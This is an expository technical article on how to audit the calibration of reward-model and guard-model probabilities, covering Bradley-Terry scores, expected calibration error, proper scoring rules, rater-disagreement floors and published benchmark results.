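# Auditing the calibration of reward-model and safety-classifier probabilities without ground-truth labels

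## What is a calibrated probability in a reward model or safety classifier?

A reward model is trained on human or AI comparisons of responses, and it gives each response a score that developers use to train language models or rank their outputs. A safety classifier gives the probability that a prompt or response breaks a safety policy, and one built on a language model is also called a guard model. People read the outputs of both as probabilities, such as a 0.8 probability that an answer is preferred or a 0.95 probability that a prompt is harmful. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. Checking this normally requires true labels, which record which answer was better or which prompt broke the policy. For these models, true labels are often missing, scarce, unreliable or disputed, so an auditor has to rely on some assumption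 instead.

### From reward scores to preference probabilities

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers collect comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. That number alone is not a probability of anything. A probability appears only when two responses to the same prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry formula. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each response $i$ has a latent strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing the strength as $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the reward score, gives

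$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

or $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for short, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, a form of cross-entropy.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101, $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Multiplying all scores by a positive number keeps the responses in the same order but changes every probability except that of an exact tie, which stays at 0.5. For scores of 2 and 1, doubling raises the probability to 0.88, halving lowers it to 0.62, and multiplying by ten raises it above 0.9999. The formula therefore requires scores in a specific unit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from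 Preferences* (2026) makes this requirement explicit by deriving Bradley-Terry from a more general model, under the assumption that the difference between two noisy quality scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale parameter of 1. Other units work if the formula includes a conversion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses chess-style Elo ratings and divides each difference by $400/\log 10$, about 174, so a gap of 100 points gives a probability of 0.64. Without that division, the same gap would give a probability of almost 1.

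Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the free constant can differ between prompts without changing the loss. Bradley-Terry therefore gives no basis for concluding that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another.

Some reward models attach a probability to a single response. According to Lambert, an outcome reward model learns from individual solutions marked correct or incorrect, rather than pairs, and applies $\sigma$ to its output to give the probability that the answer is correct.

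### From "safe" and "unsafe" to a probability of harm

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described the design that many guard models follow. The model receives a written list of prohibited categories together with a conversation, and its first output token (a token is a word or piece of a word) must be "safe" or "unsafe". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. The auditor takes the two logits that matter and normalises over them alone:

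$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry expression with two label words in place of two responses, and it responds to addition and multiplication as that expression does. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to guard models with different label words ("harmful" and "unharmful", "yes" and "no").

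Normalising over two tokens discards the probability the model gives to all other tokens. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.03, "safe" 0.01, and other tokens the remaining 0.96. After normalising, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.75. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) normalises over two tokens but keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control. *Granite Guardian* (2024) instead adds up the probabilities of all high-ranking tokens that contain "yes" or "no" in any capitalisation. One model can yield several probabilities for the same prompt, so an audit has to specify which one the deployed system uses.

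The auditor often knows less about commercial moderation services. OpenAI's moderation guide describes its category scores, which run from 0 to 1, as the model's "confidence" that the input contains content in the category. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their study, saying that the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". Inan and colleagues used the highest category score as the overall score for services of this kind. That is reasonable for ranking, but it can understate the probability of a violation. If two mutually exclusive violations each have a probability of 0.4, the probability of some violation is 0.8, but the highest score is 0.4.

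### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to an event for input $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if

$$P(y = 1 \mid f(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that the model outputs.}$$

The standard illustration, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) repeats, is a weather forecaster: of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% should be rainy. The definition concerns groups of cases. No single prompt can show that 0.7 was the wrong number for it. (The phrase "reward calibration" also has an unrelated use, as in Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, for removing biases such as a preference for longer responses from reward scores.)

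A reliability diagram plots the comparison. The auditor sorts predictions into bins, then plots the average predicted probability in each bin on the horizontal axis against the observed frequency on the vertical one. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the model's probabilities are too high, and points above it that they are too low. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

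$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\,\bigr|.$$

An auditor might have a guard model and 100 prompts with trusted labels, which are labels the auditor accepts as true for the audit.

| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Prompts | Average prediction | Actually unsafe | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 50 | 0.10 | 10 (0.20) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
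| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 0.50 | 9 (0.45) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 21 (0.70) | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.12. The predictions are overconfident, being too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top. If all 100 prompts are put in a single bin, the average prediction is 0.42 and the observed frequency is 0.40, so the ECE drops to 0.02 because errors in opposite directions cancel. More generally, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) treats the binned ECE as an approximation that can miss some forms of miscalibration, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes that it depends strongly on the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that sample size also matters. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning scheme and sample size.

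Published calibration figures also differ in which event the probability refers to. Liu and colleagues measure confidence calibration, which is whether the predicted class, "safe" or "unsafe", is correct as often as its probability implies. This is weaker than the definition above. For example, a classifier might assign "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 for half the prompts and 0.1 for the other half, when 80% of the first half and none of the second are unsafe. Its confidence in the predicted class is always 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time overall, so its confidence calibration is perfect even though both unsafe-probabilities are off by 0.1.

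Preference datasets for reward models usually store each pair of responses as chosen and rejected, so the event "the chosen response is preferred" has a frequency of 100% by construction. The auditor therefore has to order the two responses in each pair in a way that does not depend on the label, such as at random.

### Ranking and calibration come apart

A model can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated, because multiplying reward scores by a positive constant changes the probabilities but preserves the order of the scores. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease on 61 patients. All five reached an AUROC of 1.00, which means that every patient with the disease scored above every patient without it. But one of them, a logistic regression, had an accuracy of only 0.77 and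 correctly classified only 39% of the healthy patients. The paper attributes this to a miscalibrated intercept that pushed most probabilities above the decision threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Qwen3Guard likewise separates unsafe from safe content well but has a high ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks became less well calibrated even as they made fewer classification errors.

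A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If 40% of prompts are unsafe, a classifier that outputs 0.4 for every prompt is calibrated but can't separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. A reward model that outputs 0.5 for every randomly ordered pair has the same problem. These models lack sharpness, the tendency to give different cases different probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) compares spam filters on 1,000 emails, of which 600 are spam. One gives every email 0.6. Another gives 0.95 to 500 emails, of which 400 are spam, and 0.05 to the other 500, of which 200 are spam. The second filter is more informative, but its ECE is 0.25, while the first filter's is zero.

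An auditor who ranks models by expected calibration error (ECE) alone could pick a useless model that predicts the base rate for every input. Switching to another calibration measure does not help much, because *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a constant base-rate prediction could beat honest, informative predictions on all the calibration measures then known. An audit therefore needs to report a measure of ranking ability alongside calibration.

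### Where the size of the number matters

Some uses need only the ranking of the scores. A developer who samples sixteen responses and keeps the one with the highest reward would keep the same response if the scores were rescaled without changing their order. Calibration matters when someone acts on the value of a score.

Calibration clearly matters when a developer sets a threshold for blocking prompts. If letting a harmful prompt through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it makes sense to block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1. That rule is only as reliable as the probabilities. In practice, developers often tune the threshold on labelled examples instead, which compensates for miscalibration as long as new data resemble the old and the model stays the same. OpenAI warns users of its moderation scores that custom policies may need recalibration as it upgrades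 the underlying model.

Escalation to humans depends even more heavily on the numbers. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language prompts, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. Otherwise it sends the prompt to review if its uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest class probability, is at least 0.45, and allows the rest. A prompt with 0.40 for unsafe and 0.60 for safe is therefore allowed without review. If 60% of such prompts are in fact harmful, the reviewers won't find out, because the policy never sends them these prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* separately counts wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence, because deployed guards are especially sensitive to confident errors and ECE averages over the whole confidence range.

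Developers can also use the probabilities as weights in training. A developer who labels new pairs with a reward model may give a pair at 0.95 more weight than a pair at 0.55, and an overconfident model then gives too much weight to pairs that are nearly even. Errors can also compound when probabilities are multiplied, which Lambert lists as one way to combine an outcome reward model's token-by-token probabilities into one score. Ten factors of 0.95 give 0.60, while ten of 0.99 give 0.90.

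### What the probability is a probability of

The definition of calibration leaves $y$ open, and for these models at least three readings of it are in use.

Under one interpretation, the correct probability is the share of a stated population of raters who would prefer the response or call the comment toxic. A probability of 0.8 is correct if 80% of them would. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests this interpretation when it describes scores based on the "perceived impact" of a text.

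A guard model usually has a different target, which is whether a text violates a written policy. The same prompt can therefore be unsafe under one policy and safe under another. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to account for this by taking examples that violated a category, deleting that category from the policy in the input, and changing the label to "safe". A calibration result for such a model applies to the policy used to label the data and may not hold under another.

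The third target is a checkable fact, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Outcome reward models are trained to predict this directly. Researchers also test ordinary Bradley-Terry models against it. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) does so on RewardBench 2, using all but one of the benchmark's categories. In the categories it uses, exactly one of four responses is correct. The choice of target can decide the outcome of an audit. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one on some class of questions. A reward model that gives the wrong answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated to the raters, but off by 0.7 as a probability that the answer is correct.

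### Four ways in which labels fail

When a company adopts a new policy, or its users start writing new kinds of prompts, there may be no labelled examples yet. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for miscalibration, is then unavailable because it divides the logits by a single number fitted on labelled examples. Liu and colleagues therefore look for substitutes.

Other work has labels, but only a few. *BanglaVeilGuard* calibrated its classifier and chose its thresholds on 348 labelled prompts. If these were split evenly into ten bins, each bin would hold about 35 prompts, and changing one label would move that bin's observed frequency by nearly three percentage points.

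Labels can also be wrong even when they are plentiful. A tired rater may misread the policy, or an LLM judge (a language model standing in for a human rater) may miss a coded request for drugs. In these cases a correct answer exists, but the label is a noisy measurement of it. More votes help. Inan and colleagues say that ToxicChat, a moderation benchmark they used, reduces label noise by requiring at least three annotators to agree on the label.

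In the last condition, raters also give different labels to one item, but none of them has made a mistake. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. If the target is what readers find toxic, these differences are part of the ground truth. A majority vote removes them, giving a comment that 45% of readers find toxic the same label as one that nobody finds toxic.

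## What do cross-entropy and other proper scoring rules measure?

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so its average depends on both a model's calibration and its ability to separate cases. ECE measures only calibration, and is zero for a model that always outputs the base rate. Developers already train reward models and guard models on cross-entropy, so an auditor often has a value for it before the audit begins. The auditor can infer little about calibration from that value without also knowing how much the raters disagree.

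### Why the true probability gets the best score

Suppose an event has a true probability $p$ and a model outputs $q$. A scoring rule assigns a loss $\ell(1,q)$ if the event occurs and $\ell(0,q)$ if it does not, so the expected loss is

$$L(p,q) = p\,\ell(1,q) + (1-p)\,\ell(0,q).$$

The rule is proper if no output has a lower expected loss than $q = p$, and strictly proper if every other output has a higher expected loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the same definition for any number of classes.

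Some natural-looking rules fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the absolute error $|y-q|$ as an example. If $p$ is 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for an output of 0.7 but only 0.30 for an output of 1. A developer who minimised absolute error would get a model that rounds its probabilities to 0 or 1.

Log loss is $-\log q$ if the event occurs and $-\log(1-q)$ if it does not, and cross-entropy is its average. The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to $q$ is

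$$-\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to $q$ has the same sign as $q - p$. The expected loss therefore falls until $q$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards, so its only minimum is at $q = p$ and log loss is strictly proper.

For the Brier score, expanding the squares gives

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model's output affects only $(q-p)^2$, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper too. (Berta and colleagues add up the squared errors for both classes, which doubles every Brier figure given here.)

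Take a set of pairs in which raters prefer the first response 70% of the time, and a reward model that gives each of those responses a probability of 0.9. Its expected log loss is

$$-0.7\log 0.9 - 0.3\log 0.1 \approx 0.765 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce. An output of 0.7 would have the lowest possible loss, 0.611. The difference of 0.154 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probability to the model's,

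$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Brier score is 0.25 against a minimum of 0.21, and the difference is simply $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

### Confident errors

A model that outputs 0.5 for the same pairs is also off by 0.2, but in the cautious direction. Its Brier score is again 0.25. Its log loss is 0.693, only 0.082 above the minimum, so by this measure its error costs about half as much as the overconfident one. The gap between the two rules widens as a model approaches certainty:

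| Probability given to an event that does not occur | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

Proper scoring rules differ in the decisions they represent. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) explain in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that a proper score can be built from the penalty for the best decisions based on the model's probabilities. Consider a guard that blocks a prompt when its probability of harm exceeds a threshold $t$, where a needless block has penalty $t$ and a missed harmful prompt has penalty $1-t$. Averaging this penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by $1/(t(1-t))$ instead gives the log loss. Log loss therefore puts most of its weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where the penalties for the two mistakes are very unequal.

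Cross-entropy's heavy penalty for confident errors suits a guard model whose rare, confident misses do the most damage. It also makes the average sensitive to bad labels, since a single mislabelled prompt can add a very large loss. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) limits this effect during training by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. The loss then uses $0.9q + 0.05$ in place of the reward model's probability $q$, so no single comparison can have a loss above $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.

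### Calibration error, lack of discrimination and irreducible uncertainty

An average score mixes several kinds of error. Let $S$ be the model's output, $C$ the frequency of the event among all cases with that output, and $Q$ the true probability given everything in the input. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected loss under any proper rule into three parts, which for the Brier score are

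$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{lack of discrimination}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}.$$

Lack of discrimination is the expected loss added by giving the same output to cases with different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this the grouping loss. For log loss, the corresponding parts are the divergence between $C$ and $S$, the information about the outcome that is in the input but not in the output, and the remaining entropy. Entropy is the lowest possible expected log loss, $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$.

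The 0.7 in the example could be an average. Suppose that for half the pairs 90% of raters prefer the first response, for the other half 50% do, and the model outputs 0.9 for every pair.

| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.154 |
| Lack of discrimination | 0.04 | 0.102 |
| Irreducible uncertainty | 0.17 | 0.509 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.765 |

Changing every 0.9 to 0.7 removes only the calibration error. To remove the lack of discrimination, the developer needs a model that can identify the coin-toss pairs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that even the irreducible part is irreducible only for a given input. If the coin tosses come from two equally large groups of readers with opposite tastes, a model that also received each reader's group as input could predict those choices perfectly.

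An auditor with labels can isolate a model's calibration error by recalibrating the model. Berta and colleagues show that this error equals the model's loss minus the lowest loss achievable by adjusting its outputs. In practice, the auditor fits an adjustment, such as temperature scaling, on one set of labelled cases and measures how much it reduces the loss on another. This reduction leaves out any error that the adjustment can't fix, which for temperature scaling means any error that remains after multiplying the logits by a single number.

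Ferrer and Ramos object to using calibration measures to compare models. They argue that the expected score already includes calibration, and that a somewhat miscalibrated model can lead to better decisions than a calibrated model with little information. This argument is good when choosing between two models on the same labelled data, because the irreducible part of the score is the same for both and cancels out. It is less useful to someone who has one deployed guard model and needs to know whether an output of 0.1 means a 10% chance of harm.

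### Why a raw cross-entropy value is not an audit

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares ways of predicting 1,812 human preferences. Always outputting 0.5 gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. A model based on the reward that each option collects reaches 0.62, and one based on regret, meaning how far each option falls short of the best behaviour, reaches 0.57. The regret model clearly predicts people better, but its loss doesn't show whether its probabilities are calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model would get 0.57 if every choice split 74 to 26, and so would a badly overconfident model that output 0.974 when the true split was 85 to 15.

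The auditor therefore needs the floor, which is the loss that would remain if the model output the exact rater shares for every pair. Published agreement rates can give a rough estimate. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier work in which annotators agreed 73% of the time about the quality of responses to general instructions. If two raters drawn independently from the same population disagree on 27% of pairs, the floor for the Brier score is half of that, 0.135, because the raters disagree about a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$ and the floor for that pair is $p(1-p)$.

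For log loss, the disagreement rate gives only a range for the floor. The floor is 0.44 nats if all pairs are equally disputed, and 0.37 if annotators split evenly on 54% of pairs and are unanimous on the rest. A reward model with a cross-entropy of 0.55 on such data would be 0.11 to 0.18 nats above the floor. This excess is an upper limit on the model's calibration error, because it also includes loss from lack of discrimination.

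### Estimating the floor from soft labels

A soft label records a probability or a share of votes instead of a single verdict. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* assigns 0.5 to each of two game clips when an annotator has no preference between them, so no model can get a loss below $\log 2 = 0.693$ on that pair. The average entropy of the labels is a lower bound on the average loss, and the paper plots it beneath the reward model's training loss. The loss stayed fairly close to the bound in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It was 50% to 100% above the bound in Hero, Q*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the bound in Enduro. The paper attributes the Enduro gap to pairs of nearly identical clips that differed by a single point. The agent still learned to play Enduro well, so the reward model was useful despite its large excess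 loss.

This floor treats every decisive label as certain. That is reasonable for the paper's synthetic annotator, which takes its labels from the game score, but its human annotators got 5% to 10% of comparisons wrong. Random mistakes at those rates would alone create a floor of 0.20 to 0.33 nats.

Datasets with several votes per pair allow a better estimate. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from four of them: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Log loss handles such labels easily because it is linear in the label. If a share $s$ of raters prefer the first response, then

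$$-s\log q - (1-s)\log(1-q)$$

is exactly the average of the losses against their separate votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes the reward-model loss in this form, with the average preference of all annotators as the label. The same averaging works when the uncertainty is about a true answer, and methods that correct scores for rater errors build on it.

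Averaging the Brier score over votes gives $(q-s)^2 + s(1-s)$, while inserting the share directly into the square gives only $(q-s)^2$. With an output of $q = 0.9$ and a share of $s = 0.7$, the first is 0.25 and the second is 0.04. Both rank models the same way, since $s(1-s)$ does not depend on the model, but comparing a score of one kind with a floor of the other gives a meaningless result.

The harder problem is that entropy estimated from a few votes is too low on average. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a response, so the true entropy is 0.611 nats. Three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 37% of the time, giving an estimate of 0, and will otherwise split two to one, giving 0.637. The average estimate is only 0.40. An auditor who subtracted this average from the loss of a perfectly calibrated model would find 0.21 nats of error where there was none. A standard correction adds $1/(2n)$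 nats for $n$ raters and two possible labels. Here it raises the average estimate to 0.57, which is still too low.

Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, solve this problem exactly for squared error, in work on medical images that experts diagnose differently. Their estimate of the excess over the floor, for one item and one class, is

$$(s-q)^2 - \frac{s(1-s)}{n-1}.$$

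The subtraction removes the part of the gap that comes from sampling only $n$ raters. With two raters per pair and a true share of 0.7, the formula averages 0 for a model that outputs 0.7 and 0.04 for one that outputs 0.9, which are the squared differences from the true share. The formula requires at least two votes per item because its denominator is zero with one vote. In a simulation with a perfect predictor, Mimori and colleagues found that the corrected estimates were much closer to zero than the uncorrected ones, even with two labels per item.

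Log loss has no equally clean solution, and the conclusion can depend on the choice of estimator. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated the lowest achievable error rate on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with about 3.4 annotators each. With seven emotion categories, the estimate ranged from 0.258 to 0.391 depending on the method used to estimate the label distributions. Allowing for careless annotation lowered the bottom of that range to 0.197. The only claim that held up in every check was that at least about 33% of one classifier's errors were unavoidable. Inoshita used different annotators to estimate the lowest achievable error rate and to score the classifier, because an estimate based on the scoring votes would fit the random noise in those votes.

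Whether careless votes should count toward the floor, the lowest expected loss any model could achieve, depends on the target. If the target is a random rater's vote, they should count, because the model can't predict when that rater will be careless. If the target is the correct reading of a policy, counting careless votes as real ambiguity makes the floor too high and hides the model's errors.

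Adding raters does not help if their task differs from the one that produced the original labels. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with about 50 labels per image. Its annotators saw heavily downscaled images, whereas the original labels came from full-size versions. The lowest possible error estimated from the annotators' labels was higher than the error an existing model had already achieved against the original labels.

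Replacing the raters with a calibrated model does not solve the problem either. Ushio and colleagues show that even perfectly calibrated soft labels can give the wrong floor. Suppose half of all prompts have a 0.9 probability of harm and half have 0.1. A model that outputs 0.5 for every prompt is calibrated, but its outputs imply a floor of 0.693 nats when the true floor is 0.325 nats.

### The score a model would expect to get

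An auditor without labels can compute a model's expected log loss by assuming its probabilities are correct, but this self-expected loss shows only how confident the model is. In the earlier example, the reward model gives the first response a 0.9 probability of winning, so its self-expected loss is $H(0.9) = 0.325$. Its actual expected loss is 0.765, and even a perfect model could not get below 0.611. Doubling all the reward scores would raise the 0.9 to 0.988 and reduce the self-expected loss to 0.066, while the actual expected loss would rise to 1.331.

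The comparison becomes useful when outcomes are available. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes comparing a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score she should expect by her own probabilities. For a single event the expected difference is

$$(p-q)(1-2q),$$

which is positive if the forecaster is overconfident or on the wrong side of 0.5, and negative if she leans the right way but too cautiously. In the post's simulations, over- and underconfidence mainly moved the self-expected score, while random noise in the forecasts had a somewhat stronger effect on the actual score.

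*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) applies a related test to text generation, comparing the entropy of a model's own output with its log loss on reference text. The test needs no annotators because the reference text supplies the outcomes.

However, a difference of zero is weak evidence of calibration. The post notes that a forecaster can guarantee it by always answering 50%. Errors can also cancel. If a model outputs 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.8, and equally often outputs 0.7 when the true frequency is 0.9, its actual and self-expected Brier scores are both 0.15.

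### When training on cross-entropy gives calibrated probabilities

Cross-entropy is lowest at the true probabilities, so a model trained on it would be calibrated if training could reach every possible function and measure the loss on the whole population. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a weaker condition is enough. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss. Such a model may still be far from the best possible predictor.

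This condition can fail when the model class is restricted. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input feature, where one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it is miscalibrated even at its lowest possible cross-entropy.

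The Bradley-Terry formula also restricts which probabilities a model can fit. Suppose 90% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 10% rank them in reverse, so each pair splits 90 to 10. The scores can't fit all three pairs, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the three pairs are equally common, the scores with the lowest cross-entropy give probabilities of about 0.84 for A over B and B over C, and about 0.96 for A over C, and more data would not correct these errors.

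Overfitting also breaks the condition, because training lowers the loss on the training set, while calibration depends on the loss on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic and not a theorem, that this is why older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly, were poorly calibrated, while networks trained on massive datasets often do better.

Reward models trained on one label per pair are especially prone to overconfidence. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so a model that can memorise the pair will push its probability towards 1 even if 30% of raters would have chosen the other response. If the label comes from a randomly chosen rater, the expected loss is the same as if the model were trained on the raters' actual split, because log loss is linear in the label. The model then has to learn the 70% from many similar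 pairs with conflicting labels. If each label is instead the majority vote of a panel, the model would learn the wrong share even with unlimited data.

Training on every annotator's vote does not guarantee that a reward model will reflect disagreement either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models both on majority labels and on all the individual annotations. Under both methods, the reward gaps were similar for pairs with high agreement and pairs that annotators disagreed about. This could happen because the models overfitted or because they could not recognise disputed pairs from their text. In the second case, the probabilities might still be right on average.

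A model can still be miscalibrated when training stops at the lowest validation loss. Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and the rest of the loss separately while training an image classifier, and the two reached their minimum at different times. The point with the lowest total loss was a compromise between them, and the model still had some calibration error there. They recommend stopping where the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then recalibrating the chosen model on held-out labels.

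## How well calibrated are reward models and safety classifiers?

Researchers have measured the calibration of reward models and guard models on public benchmarks, where every item has a label. In one study of guard models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 3% to almost 70% before any recalibration. ECE depends heavily on how a study defines the correct labels and chooses its test items, so a model with a lower ECE in one study is not necessarily better than a model with a higher ECE in another.

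### Pairs of responses

A Bradley-Terry probability describes a pair of responses, so the most direct test uses pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one response to each prompt as better, which the paper treated as the truth. Since the marked response always wins, the paper entered each pair twice, in both orders, with opposite labels. The ECE was below 10% for reward models built on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and it typically stayed below that level with other training data and with base models of up to 32 billion parameters.

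These reward models also give each response a range of plausible rewards. The upper bound on the probability that A beats B combines the highest plausible reward for A with the lowest for B, and the lower bound does the reverse. If A scores 2 ± 0.5 and B scores 1 ± 0.5, the estimate is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, with bounds of $\sigma(0) = 0.50$ and $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. *RewardUQ* defines a separate calibration error for each bound. The lower error measures how far lower bounds lie above the observed frequencies, and the upper error measures how far upper bounds lie below them. If A won 45% of such pairs, the lower error for them would be 0.05.

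With preferences, the two errors are equal. Reversing the pair gives B an upper bound of 0.50, but B wins 55% of the time, so the error is again 0.05. The paper therefore reports a single bound error. It was below 1% for the two base models and typically below 4% in all settings, but it rose sharply for one type of ensemble at 32 billion parameters.

A low bound error alone is easy to achieve, because bounds of 0 and 1 are never wrong. *RewardUQ*'s ranking of models therefore also rewards correct predictions whose reward ranges don't overlap and penalises incorrect ones. The paper's ECEs are probably better than those of an ordinary reward model, because *RewardUQ* discarded any training settings with an ECE above 5% or a bound error above 1% on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons before choosing among the rest. Its results show what developers can get when they have labels and select for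 calibration.

Benchmarks of this kind also favour pairs with a clear winner, which can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a reward model gives the first response a 0.7 probability of winning in each of a group of pairs. Raters split evenly on half the pairs and prefer the first response 90 to 10 on the other half. The model is calibrated on this group, since the first response wins 70% of the time. If the curators drop the evenly split pairs, the first response wins 90% of the time on the rest, and the model looks underconfident by 0.2. A second model whose reward scores are 2.6 times as large would give a probability of 0.9 and look perfectly calibrated on the benchmark, although it would be overconfident on the original pairs.

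### The best of four responses

*Calibrated Preference Learning* tested the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, taking as the truth the one response in four that the benchmark marks as correct. The paper turned the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists:

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}.$$

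Its appendix writes the formula with $r_i$ in place of $e^{r_i}$, which is correct only if $r_i$ is the positive strength rather than the usual reward score. The ECE pools the probabilities of all four responses into ten bins.

Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest with the overall leaderboard score, but it was imperfect. Part of it arises because pooled ECE itself depends on accuracy. Suppose a model always assigns 0.97 to its top response and 0.01 to each of the other three. If the top response is correct for 80% of prompts, the ECE pooled over all four responses is 8.5%. If it is correct for 90%, the ECE falls to 3.5%, although the model's probabilities are unchanged. Pooling also understates the error on the top response, which in the first case is 17 percentage points, twice the pooled ECE.

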